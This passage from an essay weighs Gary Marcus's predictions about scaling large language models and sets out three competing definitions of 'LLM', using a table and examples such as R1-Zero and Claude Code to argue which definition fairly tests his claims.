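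Marcus presents the hybrids as a vindication, but he also dismisses the added code as "patches" and says the field has to start again from scratch. These views are consistent if he thinks companies have moved in the right direction but done it badly. In that case, though, Claude Code's success only weakly supports the kind of system he has in mind, which nobody has built at this scale.

### What still counts as an LLM

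Part of this dispute is about a word. People use "LLM" for at least three things, and it matters which of them someone means:

| Definition of an LLM | Is R1-Zero one? | Is Claude Code one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A network trained only to predict text | No | No |
| A network trained first to predict text, whatever training follows | Yes | No, but it contains one |
| Any product built around such a network | Yes | Yes |

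By switching between definitions, a sceptic and an enthusiast can each avoid being wrong whatever happens. Suppose that in 2028 a $100 billion system handles unexpected situations well. The sceptic can use the first definition to say that pure LLMs failed, as predicted, and that the success came from RL and conventional code. The enthusiast can use the third to say that scaling LLMs worked. If the system does badly instead, the sceptic can use the third definition to say that LLMs have failed again, and the enthusiast can blame the harness rather than the model inside it.

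The second definition is the fairest for judging Marcus's prediction because it matches how he used the term. The chatbots he criticised in 2024 had all gone through post-training, and a year later he treated Grok 3 as a test of what scaling LLMs can do. By this definition R1-Zero and Astra are LLMs, so their successes are evidence against his prediction and their failures support it. Results that depend on an elaborate harness aren't evidence either way until someone has also tested the model with a minimal one.

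This definition may not last. RL took only about 2% of the computation that produced R1-Zero, so "a text predictor with some extra training" is a natural description of that model. The description would fit much less well if a developer spent half of a $100 billion site's computation on RL, even though the network would have the same architecture and still produce one token at a time. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that progress in algorithms can blur the distinction between the phases of training, but he thinks creating the model can still be separated from the methods that draw out its abilities.
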